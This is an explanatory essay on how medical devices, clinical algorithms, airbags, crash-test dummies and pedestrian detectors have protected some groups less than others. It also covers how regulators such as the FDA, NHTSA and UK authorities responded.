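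| Hospitals | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2020 | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) |
| 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) |

Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and the state of patients' hearts and circulation barely changed them.

Undark, a science magazine, reported that the devices had missed three times as many cases of low oxygen in Black patients. The letter measured a slightly different quantity, the share of reassuring readings that were wrong. That share depends partly on how common low oxygen is in each group, so it could differ between groups even if the devices worked equally well for everyone.

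Comparing oximeter readings directly with blood tests avoids most of this difficulty and still shows a gap. Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry*, studied 24,504 COVID-19 patients in a network of 186 US hospitals. After adjusting for age, illness and other factors, they found that oximeters overestimated oxygen saturation by 0.93 percentage points more in Black patients than in white patients, and by 0.49 points more in Hispanic patients than in white patients.

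*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* argues that Sjoding and colleagues' result may not apply to every oximeter model because they pooled devices from several manufacturers. This is a good reason to test models separately, but patients usually can't choose which one their hospital uses. Most hospital studies also recorded patients' race rather than their skin colour, which varies a lot within each race.

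Other researchers have found the same pattern elsewhere, though often with a smaller gap. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reported a rate of hidden low oxygen of 9.6% for Black children and 5.8% for white children. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans on general wards, found that readings for Black patients were both more biased and less precise. Among COVID-19 patients with true saturations of 85% to 89%, Crooks and colleagues found that oximeters overestimated saturation by an average of 5.8 points for Asian patients, 3.9 for Black patients and 2.4 for white patients.

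### From a wrong reading to a worse outcome

A wrong reading injures a patient only if it changes their care in a way that makes them worse. During the pandemic, doctors used oxygen thresholds to decide who should get remdesivir, an antiviral, and dexamethasone, a steroid that reduces deaths among severely ill patients. If an oximeter read too high, a patient's true oxygen level could be low enough to qualify for treatment without anyone noticing.

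Ashraf Fawzy and colleagues first estimated the resulting delay in 2022. ACP Hospitalist's *Pulse ox less accurate in non-White patients, affects COVID-19 treatment* (2022) reports that they compared 32,282 pairs of readings from 1,216 patients and used the results to predict the true oxygen levels of 6,673 patients. Some of these patients had probably qualified for treatment before their oximeters showed it. At any given time, Black patients in this group were 29% less likely than white patients to have their eligibility recognised, and Hispanic patients were 23% less likely. Medical Xpress' *Oxygen saturation overestimated in minority COVID-19 patients* (2022) reports that doctors never recognised the eligibility of 23.7% of the group, and that more than half of those they missed were Black. Among patients whose eligibility doctors did eventually recognise, Black patients waited a median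 of one hour longer than white patients.

These delays were estimated with a statistical model because most of the patients had no blood test to compare with their oximeter readings. The 2023 study measured delays directly in 8,635 patients who had a blood test and whose oximeters had shown at least 94% on admission. Fawzy and colleagues called a patient's need for treatment unrecognised if the first blood test showed less than 94% while the oximeter read 94% or more. After adjustment, the odds of an unrecognised need were 46% higher for Black patients than for white patients, and 18% higher for Hispanic patients.

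The researchers then compared patients whose need for treatment the oximeter had missed with patients whose need it had detected. The first group waited a median of 7.3 hours for treatment, and the second waited 6.5 hours.

| Outcome | Hidden need compared with recognised need | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of receiving treatment | 0.90 times | 0.83 to 0.97 |
| Odds of readmission within 30 days | 2.41 times | 1.39 to 4.18 |
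| Odds of dying or leaving for a hospice | 0.84 times | 0.71 to 1.01 |
| Length of stay | 1.4 days shorter | 3.1 days shorter to 0.2 days longer |

The study measured both a delay and a bad outcome, the readmissions, but found no significant difference in deaths. It also can't prove that the oximeters caused the readmissions. A delay of less than an hour seems a small cause for more than twice the odds of readmission, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the study left out patients who never had a blood test. If their oximeters were wrong, nobody would have found out, and these patients may have fared worse.

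Fawzy and colleagues found no evidence that the effects were worse for Black patients than for white ones when an oximeter missed a patient's need for treatment. The error seems to harm anyone it affects, but it happens to Black patients more often. A safety engineer could therefore justify fixing the oximeter without mentioning race, but might never have found the extra risk to Black patients without comparing racial groups.

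The evidence about serious injury is weaker. Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, linked hidden low oxygen to organ dysfunction and death, but very ill patients may simply be harder to measure. In a British hospital, patients entering intensive care with COVID-19 had similar oximeter readings whatever their ethnicity, but blood tests showed a median oxygen saturation of 91.6% for Indian and Pakistani patients and 94.4% for white patients. *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* infers that some patients were moved too late, though it compared their condition on transfer, not how long they had waited. A letter to a medical journal, *A requirement for the use of supplementary oxygen to guide medical treatment*, suggests that oximeters contributed to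 excess deaths among ethnic minorities in England and Wales, but it does not trace any death to a reading.

The systematic review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* found too little evidence for firm conclusions about unequal clinical harm, but fairly consistent evidence that patients with hidden low oxygen do worse than other patients. The performance gap is well established. The delay is likely but seems short on average, and the number of resulting deaths, if any, is unknown.

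### What the regulator did

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews oximeters sold for medical use. In 2013 it recommended that manufacturers test each one on at least ten healthy adults, including at least two with "darkly pigmented" skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. Two people are far too few to show how a device performs on dark skin, and the FDA let manufacturers decide what counted as dark.

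Many manufacturers apparently ignored even this guidance. Researchers led by a team at Johns Hopkins searched the summaries of FDA clearances for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity and skin colour. Sleep Review reports that these terms appeared in 4.1% of summaries before the guidance and 25% of those since 2016. This is only a rough measure of compliance, because a company could have tested properly and left the details out of its summary. But doctors reading the other 75% couldn't tell whether the
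company had done the testing.

In February 2021, two months after Sjoding and colleagues published their letter, the FDA issued a safety communication warning that skin pigmentation, poor circulation, nail polish and other factors could make pulse oximeter readings inaccurate. In November 2022, an expert panel told the agency that the difference in performance increased the risk to patients with dark skin, and that circulation and other factors explained part of the difference. The agency then published a discussion paper and held a second panel. It issued new draft guidance in January 2025.

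FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) recommends testing each new device on at least 150 healthy adults. The testers would sort them by the Monk Skin Tone scale, which has ten shades, into light, medium and dark groups, each with at least a quarter of the participants. They would also measure skin colour with an instrument and express it as an angle, which is lower for darker skin. A device should then meet three criteria:

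- **Overall accuracy:** its root mean square error, calculated by squaring each error, averaging the squares and taking the square root, is below 3 percentage points.
- **Gap between skin-tone groups:** the average error of any two groups differs by less than 1.5 points when true saturation is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%.
- **Gap by measured colour:** the same limits hold between skin colours 100 points apart on the instrument's scale.

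The draft combines a safety engineer's limit on error with a fairness researcher's limit on the gap between groups. The 0.93-point difference that Fawzy and colleagues found between Black and white patients would still fit within the 1.5-point limit, although the comparison is rough because they recorded race rather than skin tone and included all oxygen levels. A device could also be much less precise on dark skin and pass, because the second and third criteria compare only average errors. Suppose a device has no average bias, but its root mean square error is 4 points for the darkest group, which supplies 30% of the readings, and 2 points for everyone else. Its overall error would be √(0.7 × 2² + 0.3 × 4²), or about 2.8 points, which is under the limit. This matters because the study of veterans found worse precision as well as more bias.

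Lipnick and colleagues call the draft a significant improvement but see several problems with it. Only half of the darkest group has to be dark by the instrument's measure, so a manufacturer could pass with 12.5% of participants in that category. Manufacturers can run their own tests, and they can warm volunteers' hands, which strengthens the signal and might hide a difference between skin colours. Healthy volunteers are also a poor substitute for sick patients. Lastly, they think the sample size of 150 could harm patients, because probably only one or two companies could run such studies soon. If that raised prices or took oximeters off the market, some patients would have none, which might be more dangerous than having an imperfect one.

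The draft also leaves out oximeters sold for sport or general wellness, which the FDA does not review. Carmel Shachar, a health law specialist at Harvard, told Undark that people may use these oximeters to decide whether to see a doctor, without knowing that the devices may work badly on dark skin.

The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had listed it only as "under construction". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the agency had moved it up to the second tier of its plans for the year ending in September 2027. FDA publishes documents in that tier if resources permit. Even the final version will not be legally binding.

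Some manufacturers have already developed new devices. Pennic (2026) reports in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* that Philips won clearance in July 2026 for a sensor with an error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. That is well under the proposed limit, but a single average doesn't show how the error differs between groups. Medtronic has announced clearance for a new processor that it designed to read more consistently across skin tones.

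Researchers are still finding new consequences. In sleep studies, doctors often count an interruption in breathing only if the patient's oxygen falls far enough. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study from Mass General Brigham in which this rule counted about 20% fewer of the interruptions visible in airflow for Black participants than for white ones. Some Black patients may therefore get a milder diagnosis than they should, or none. The researchers measured the undercount, but any resulting lack of treatment is an inference.

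People have described the oximeter's errors as both a bias problem and a safety problem since the start of the recent debate. Sjoding and colleagues called their letter "Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement", and the commentary *Undiagnosed and Undertreated* calls oximeters racially biased devices. AHRQ PSNet's *Racial bias in pulse oximetry measurement*, an entry on the US government's Patient Safety Network, lists Sjoding's letter as patient safety research. The FDA put its first warning in a safety communication and later wrote of "disparate performance". Bickler's 2005 paper had presented the problem as one of accuracy and prompted much less action, so the word "bias" may have helped to get attention in 2020. But the pandemic, which had put oximeters in millions of homes, may also have helped, as may the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, which had drawn attention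 to racism that summer.

### When cost stood in for illness

A medical tool can fail one group even when its inputs and arithmetic are correct. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They studied commercial software that US health systems use to find patients with complicated illnesses who need extra help, such as more nursing support and easier appointments. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score, automatically selected the top 3% for the extra-help programme, and referred others in the top 45% to their doctors, who could decide whether to enrol them.

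Among patients whose scores were at the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. On average, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

The software did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people's care costs more. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Poorer access to care and less trust in doctors are likely reasons. The software predicted those lower costs well, so it gave Black patients lower scores.

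Fairness researchers would call the score roughly calibrated for cost, because Black and white patients with the same score later had about the same medical costs, but badly calibrated for illness. A developer who tested the score only against cost, which it was trained to predict, would have found little wrong. Collecting more data on Black patients' costs would not have helped.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect in two ways. First, they imagined replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This swap would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Second, they trained new models on the same records with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active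 chronic illnesses. The second result is more useful to a developer because it shows how much a simple change of target can alter the makeup of the highest-risk group.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more chronic illnesses than white patients. When the researchers and the company tried a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

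The researchers in this case measured unequal access to a programme, not injuries or delays in treatment. Any effect on patients' health has to be inferred from how well such programmes work. In *Health Care Hotspotting* (2020), Amy Finkelstein and colleagues reported that a well-known programme in Camden, New Jersey, did not reduce readmissions in a randomised trial. Other programmes may do more. But if a programme doesn't help the people in it, leaving someone out may do no medical harm, though it is still unequal treatment.

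Obermeyer and colleagues called the problem racial bias, and officials treated it mainly as discrimination. Within days of publication, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software. They cited state anti-discrimination law and told the company to stop using the software unless it could show that it did not discriminate. Wider rules took until May 2024, when the US Department of Health and Human Services required health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in the tools they use to make decisions about care. The safety label seems to have played little part, understandably, since the software worked as designed and nobody could identify a patient it had injured. Calling the problem unfair was enough to get a quick response from the regulators and a tested fix from the company.

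### Models that miss illness

Models that read medical images can do more direct harm, because a false "healthy" result may mean a sick person is sent home. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues studied this risk in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021). They trained models on three large public collections totalling more than 700,000 chest X-rays and counted how often a model reported no finding for someone whose record showed disease. In the collection with the most information about patients, the models made this mistake more often for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. The mistake was often even more common for people in more than one of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

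Mélanie Bernhardt, Charles Jones and Ben Glocker replied in 2022 that faults in the data could have produced some of these gaps. For example, software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and it may have made more mistakes for some groups than for others. If so, part of the apparent underdiagnosis would come from errors in the diagnoses used to test the model. The objection makes the estimates of the gaps less reliable, but it is not a reason for hospitals to assume that a model works equally well for everyone.

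Newer image models still work worse for some patients. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested models that learn from X-rays and their written reports, without a separate diagnosis label for each image. Across five X-ray collections from different countries, the models underdiagnosed disadvantaged groups more than radiologists did, and Black women were among the worst affected.

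Both image studies used stored X-rays, so no patient's treatment depended on the results. The harm is inferred from what would probably happen if a hospital relied on such a model. There was no product for a regulator to recall. Both teams wrote mainly about bias and fairness, though a missed diagnosis is also a patient safety concern.

Outside imaging, *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that support decisions in hospitals. One predicts which intensive care patients will die, one predicts whether a transplanted organ will fail, and one sorts emergency patients by urgency. The researchers left each model unchanged and reported its results separately for different groups of patients.

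Roller and colleagues found that the first model performed significantly better for white patients than for Black patients, but the largest figures exaggerate the difference. The model's precision-recall score, which is higher when a model finds most of the patients who die without many false alarms, was 0.62 for white patients, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. This score also tends to be lower when fewer people die. A model that guessed at random would score about the same as the death rate, which was 9% for Black patients and 13% overall. The score for Black patients was therefore about 5.0 times what guessing would achieve, while the overall score of 0.61 was about 4.7 times. On a measure that doesn't depend on the death rate, the gap was much smaller, with scores of 0.86 for Black patients and 0.89 for white patients.

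The emergency model's results are easier to connect to danger, because a child whom staff wrongly placed in a less urgent category could wait too long for a doctor. The model missed 22% of the children in the most urgent category, compared with 14% of all patients there. But the researchers estimated that about 30% of the urgency labels in the hospital's records were wrong, so some of the model's apparent misses may have been correct.

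Roller and colleagues describe these gaps as bias and argue that testing for them would make medical AI safer as well as fairer. They would not ban every model that performs unequally, because an imperfect model with clear warnings may still be better than no help. They want each model to come with something like the leaflet in a packet of medicine, which would list its results for different groups and warn doctors about patients who were rare in its training data. The EU's AI Act already requires this kind of information, where appropriate, for high-risk systems.

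A leaflet might not help much. Lipnick and colleagues doubt that clinicians will read the leaflets that come with oximeters or understand the error statistics in them. A doctor who knows that a model misses urgent cases more often in children still has to work out which children it has missed. That may mean examining all of them again, which would take up time that the emergency department bought the model to save.

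## What happened when vehicles protected some people less?

Cars protected some people less than others long before they used machine learning. The regulators who dealt with this treated it as a problem with safety equipment or with the tests that carmakers had to pass, and they rarely spoke of fairness.

### Airbags that killed the smallest passengers

US frontal crash rules once relied on tests with only one size of dummy, that of an average man. A carmaker drove a car into a barrier at 30 mph (48 km/h) with these dummies unbelted in the front seats, and the forces on them had to stay below set limits. This made some sense in 1984, when the government issued the rule that brought airbags into ordinary cars and only about 14% of Americans wore seat belts. But to protect an unbelted man weighing 78 kg, an airbag must inflate at up to about 200 mph.

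Anyone very close to the bag as it starts to inflate takes much of that force. Short drivers sit nearer the wheel, an unbelted child slides forward when the car brakes, and a rear-facing baby seat holds the baby's head close to the dashboard. By November 1997, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, had confirmed 87 deaths caused by airbags in fairly slow crashes. Forty-nine of the dead were children, and many of the adults were short women. NHTSA also estimated that airbags had saved about 2,600 people, so on average they were clearly a success.

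*Reductions in Deaths in Frontal Crashes Among Right Front Passengers in Vehicles Equipped With Passenger Air Bags* (Braver, Ferguson and colleagues, 1997) found that the air bags cut front passengers' risk of dying in a frontal crash by 18% overall but raised it by 34% for children under 10. A fairness researcher would call this kind of breakdown by group disaggregated evaluation. The road safety researchers who did it needed no theory of fairness to see that the air bags were killing children.

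NHTSA could hardly call these airbags defective in general, because they met the federal standard, so it changed the standard. In March 1997 it allowed an easier test, which let carmakers fit weaker bags. From January 1998 it let some owners install a switch to turn the bag off, for example if they had to carry a baby in the front seat. Congress then ordered the agency to protect people of different sizes. The agency's rule of May 2000, which carmakers phased in between 2003 and 2006, added test dummies representing a small woman and children aged one, three and six. For the child dummies, the car had to either switch the passenger bag off or inflate it gently enough to be safe.

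The new tests set separate limits for each dummy but did not require everyone to face the same risk. The average male dummy's chest could compress by up to 63 mm, and the small female dummy's by up to 52 mm. NHTSA looked for the bodies most at risk and set a tolerable level of force for each, as a safety engineer would.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, counts more than 290 airbag deaths from 1990 to 2008. Nearly 90% were in vehicles made before 1998. Weaker airbags probably explain much of the improvement, although parents had also learned to put children in the back seat. More than 80% of the people killed were unbelted or badly restrained.

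### The average man in the driver's seat

The dummy that carmakers have used most, the Hybrid III, dates from the 1970s and represents a man 175 cm tall. The small female dummy that NHTSA added in 2000 is about 150 cm tall and weighs 49 kg, smaller than roughly 95% of American women. Engineers made it largely by shrinking the male design. The reasoning for using these two sizes was that a car that protects both a very small woman and an average man should protect most people in between.

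Injury records suggest that this reasoning was incomplete. *Vulnerability of Female Drivers Involved in Motor Vehicle Crashes* (Bose, Segui-Gomez and Crandall, 2011) studied US crashes from 1998 to 2008 and found that a belted woman's odds of severe injury were 47% higher than a belted man's in a comparable crash. *Automobile injury trends in the contemporary fleet* (Forman, Poplin and colleagues, 2019) put the difference at 73% for serious injuries in frontal crashes. The second study adjusted for height, age, body mass and crash severity, so women's smaller average size cannot explain all of the difference.

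Differences between the crashes explain another part. Brumbelow and Jermakian, two IIHS researchers, asked in *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males* which differences come from women's bodies and which come from the cars they drive. Women in their data tended to drive smaller, lighter cars, and in two-vehicle collisions they were more often in the struck vehicle. When the researchers compared similar crashes, the gap in serious injuries shrank a good deal, but women were still more likely to suffer moderate injuries, especially to the legs.

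The gap in deaths has also narrowed. NHTSA's *Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts* (2022) estimated that a woman was about 18% more likely than a man to die from a similar impact in vehicles from model years 1960 to 2009, but only about 3% more likely in those from 2015 to 2020. Better belts and airbags seem to have helped women more than men, even though the official dummies had hardly changed. That weakens the claim that the dummies explain why women are more likely to die, but the estimates don't cover injuries such as broken legs.

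In November 2025 the US Department of Transportation published the design of a new female dummy, THOR-05F, modeled on women's bodies. It has many more sensors than the old female dummy, including in the legs. But NHTSA still needed to make a further rule before it could use the new dummy for safety ratings or require carmakers to use it. The new dummy is also the same size as the old one, so US tests will still have no dummy that represents a woman of average height. Swedish researchers led by Astrid Linder presented a dummy of average female size in 2022, but they built it to study rear impacts.

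By then, campaigners were calling the use of male crash-test dummies sex discrimination. Caroline Criado Perez's book *Invisible Women* (2019) made the 47% figure famous, and the complaint may well have made officials act sooner. But the proposed remedies were all changes to test design, so nobody had to choose between a fairness remedy and a safety one.

### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

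Carmakers use crash dummies to represent people they already know will be in the car, but a pedestrian detector first has to identify that a person is there. Since 2019, researchers have tested whether these detectors miss some people more often than others.

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, used BDD100K, a collection of street images from New York and the San Francisco area. They kept only pedestrians who appeared large enough in the images for someone to judge their skin tone, and divided them into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups. The main test covered 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people.

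A detector draws a box around each person it finds. Wilson and colleagues scored it by average precision, which is high when the detector finds most people and seldom draws a box where there is nobody. A box counted as correct if it overlapped enough with one drawn by a human:

Overlap = area that both boxes cover / area that either box covers

When a detector's box had to overlap the correct box by at least 75%, the average score across eight models was 67.1% for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 55.9% for darker-skinned ones. When the required overlap was 50%, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. Most of the difference was therefore in how tightly the detectors drew the boxes. A loose box could still lead to a wrong estimate of how far away someone is, but it is much less dangerous than missing the person entirely.

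The sample was also small. The researchers calculated that they would have needed about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned pedestrians to confirm a gap of five points. At night the gap reversed in the model they checked, but only 15 darker-skinned people appeared in the night images. One experiment was still encouraging, because it improved detection of darker-skinned people without worsening it for lighter-skinned people. When the researchers made errors on darker-skinned people count three times as much during training, the strict score rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for that group and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people.

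Four years later, a larger study by Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, attracted far more attention. They tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets. They labelled pedestrians as adults or children and as male or female, and took the skin tone labels from the earlier study. They measured the miss rate, the share of people for whom the detector drew no box with at least 50% overlap.

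The preprint reported that the detectors missed children more often than adults by 19.67 percentage points, and dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people by 7.52 points. In the October 2024 revision, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the gap for children was 20.14 points, but the gap for skin tone had disappeared. The detectors missed 30.15% of light-skinned people and 29.71% of dark-skinned people. Three of the eight detectors showed a significant difference by skin tone, and all three missed light-skinned people more often. Both versions used the same number of skin tone labels, so the change probably came from how the team ran the detectors or calculated the results.

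The result for children held up for every detector:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 30.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 16.9 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 |

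Someone who picked the detector with the smallest gap between children and adults would choose CSP, which misses half of the children. Faster R-CNN has a wider gap, but it misses about half as many children as CSP, and far fewer adults.

Li and colleagues think size is a likely cause, since children take up less of the image and all the detectors performed poorly on small figures. They did not compare children with adults who appeared equally small, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to size. If most of it is, a sharper camera might help more than extra pictures of children would.

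Darkness made the detectors worse for everybody:

| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light-skinned people | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark-skinned people | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The skin tone figures come from a single dataset, so they can be compared with each other but not with the other rows. The preprint reported that the disadvantage for dark-skinned people grew from 7.14 points by day to 9.86 at night, but in the revised figures neither skin tone difference is statistically significant. A gap between men and women did appear at night, and it was significant for six of the eight detectors. The percentages for children at night are rough, since they imply a sample of only 71.

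Most of the publicity came before the revision. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* quoted one of the researchers, who said that earlier unfair systems might deny people a service, while cars could severely injure them. The risk of injury is still a good reason to test detectors, but the published evidence now supports the concern about children and not the one about skin tone.

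### From an image to a real car

The researchers scored single images, so a miss rate of 44% does not mean that a car would miss 44% of the children in its path. A car receives many images a second and has more chances to detect someone as it gets closer. Many automated cars also carry radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and does not need daylight. The eight detectors are research models, and The Next Web (2023) reported that carmakers don't publish details of their own. It also reported that Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, was confident that carmakers' detectors have the same problems because companies typically build on similar open-source systems. That is plausible for children, but it is an inference.

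Tests of cars on sale give more direct evidence, though few compare groups. In 2019 the American Automobile Association drove four models towards pedestrian dummies at 20 mph. The cars avoided an adult dummy crossing in daylight about 40% of the time, and hit a child dummy that darted out from between two parked cars 89% of the time. Only the child dummy was partly hidden, so the test can't separate the effect of size from that of sudden appearance.

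The IIHS tested three cars at night with an adult dummy in different clothes. It found in January 2025 that two of the cars did badly when the dummy wore reflective strips like those on a road worker's uniform. One, a Honda CR-V, did not slow down at all. Fairness researchers don't usually study road workers, and a test that sorted pedestrians only by age, sex and skin tone would have missed this problem.

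Companies may know more than they publish. *Cruise Knew Its Self-Driving Cars Had Problems Recognizing Children* (Biddle, 2023), an article in The Intercept, described internal safety documents from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. According to the documents, the cars might not take extra care around children, and Cruise had little data for estimating the risk because its cars had encountered so few small pedestrians. Cruise replied that it gave children the highest priority and that the risk of hitting one was very low. Its staff had treated unequal protection as part of a risk assessment, and they lacked data about children, as the academics had.

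No published investigation appears to have traced a real crash to a detector that works worse for one age group or skin tone. *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classes the 2023 preprint as an incident. It acknowledges that companies do not use exactly the software the researchers tested, and infers that the harm is plausible and continuing. Readers who count such entries could easily mistake a laboratory result for an injury.

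Investigators would also find such a link hard to prove. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected the child as soon as the child came into view and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. If that is right, detection was not the problem. NHTSA's investigators asked whether the car had been careful enough for a street full of children at drop-off time.

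### The crash in Tempe

The best-documented death involves a group that the software left out in another way. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver behind the wheel, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, about 110 metres from the nearest crosswalk.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, reconstructed what the software did. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives roughly this sequence:

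1. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which left time to stop.
2. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian.
3. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions when it predicted her path. It kept treating her as if she were standing still or moving along a lane, when she was walking steadily across the road.
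4. With 1.2 seconds left, it recognised that she was in the car's path. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to avoid braking for false alarms.
5. The car started to slow 0.2 seconds before it hit her at 39 mph.

According to the Board, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber's engineers had in effect assumed that people cross at crosswalks. Most pedestrians who die on American roads are hit away from intersections, so the assumption left out many of the people who most needed protection.

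This failure differed from the performance gaps that the detection studies measured. The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, and the Board did not suggest that her sex, age or skin colour affected the result. The car would probably have passed a test that compared miss rates across such groups. The group at risk was defined by where people cross, which depends partly on where cities put crosswalks. An engineer could have found the problem by asking which pedestrians the software could not represent.

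The Board blamed the crash mainly on the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of drivers and its safety culture, and listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as a contributing factor. Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history and allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Neither the Board's findings, the software changes nor the conviction required anyone to show that Herzberg had been treated worse than another pedestrian.

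### Who counts in Britain's safety principles?

Britain has come closer than most countries to writing equal protection into its rules for automated vehicles. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which advise on reforming the law, spent four years reviewing the subject. They consulted on whether an automated car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer overall than the average driver. All three standards compare cars with drivers rather than comparing how safe different pedestrians are. But the Commissions' final report, published in January 2022, recommended that companies applying for authorisation submit an equality impact assessment along with the evidence that their cars are safe.

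Later that year the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then the government's advisory body on data ethics, argued in *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* that regulators should look at how risk is distributed as well as at average risk. Koopman and Widen later made a similar argument.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. Automated cars could meet both aims even if some people became less safe.

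In June 2025 the government asked for evidence and proposed a separate principle on equality and fairness. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a summary of the 80 responses, reports that 85% of the 59 people and organisations who answered the question supported the principle. Many worried about the failures that researchers had studied. They said sensors might overlook children because of their height, software might not recognise wheelchair users or people with guide dogs, and face recognition has often failed people who aren't white. Some noted that companies don't test their cars on dummies of varied appearance, a long-standing complaint. No disability group or university responded.

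Only 10% were opposed. One objection was that draft United Nations rules already dealt with fairness, so another requirement would add complexity without making anybody safer. Another was that fairness "was not relevant to road safety". The airbag deaths are strong evidence against this second objection, at least where unfairness means unequal protection from injury. The objection is stronger against some of the broader suggestions, such as fair pricing and service in poorer areas, which matter but don't belong in a test of whether a car can drive safely.

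The draft statement of June 2026 has ten principles and no separate one on fairness. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation paper that accompanies it, says that safer roads overall should not come at the expense of any group. Eight of the principles don't mention groups of people at risk. They tell cars to obey traffic law, stay under control, respond to hazards, adapt to weather and road conditions, behave predictably, cooperate with emergency services, keep within their design limits and suit the place where they operate. Groups appear in the other two:

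- **Principle 6** says that automated cars should improve road safety "for all", which includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".
- **Principle 7** says that they should interact safely with all road users, and names pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people.

This protects groups from being made less safe to improve the average, but it doesn't guarantee them equal protection. Suppose automated cars cut deaths among adult pedestrians by half and deaths among child pedestrians by 5%. Everyone is safer, so the cars would seem to satisfy principle 6, although children now face a higher risk relative to adults than before. If child deaths rose by 5% instead, the cars would fail to improve safety for all, and ministers would have to decide whether the rise was "disproportionate". The draft doesn't define that word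 or specify whether a "group of road users" means cyclists and pedestrians or could also mean women and people with dark skin.

The principles would guide the minister's decision without dictating it. The Department for Transport decided against a numerical target because early fleets will be too small to produce reliable statistics. It plans to judge cars mainly by their behaviour in tests. That makes the choice of test pedestrians important, as it was for crash dummies, but the draft contains little about it. Principle 10 calls for data that represent British drivers but doesn't cover whether the data should also represent British pedestrians.

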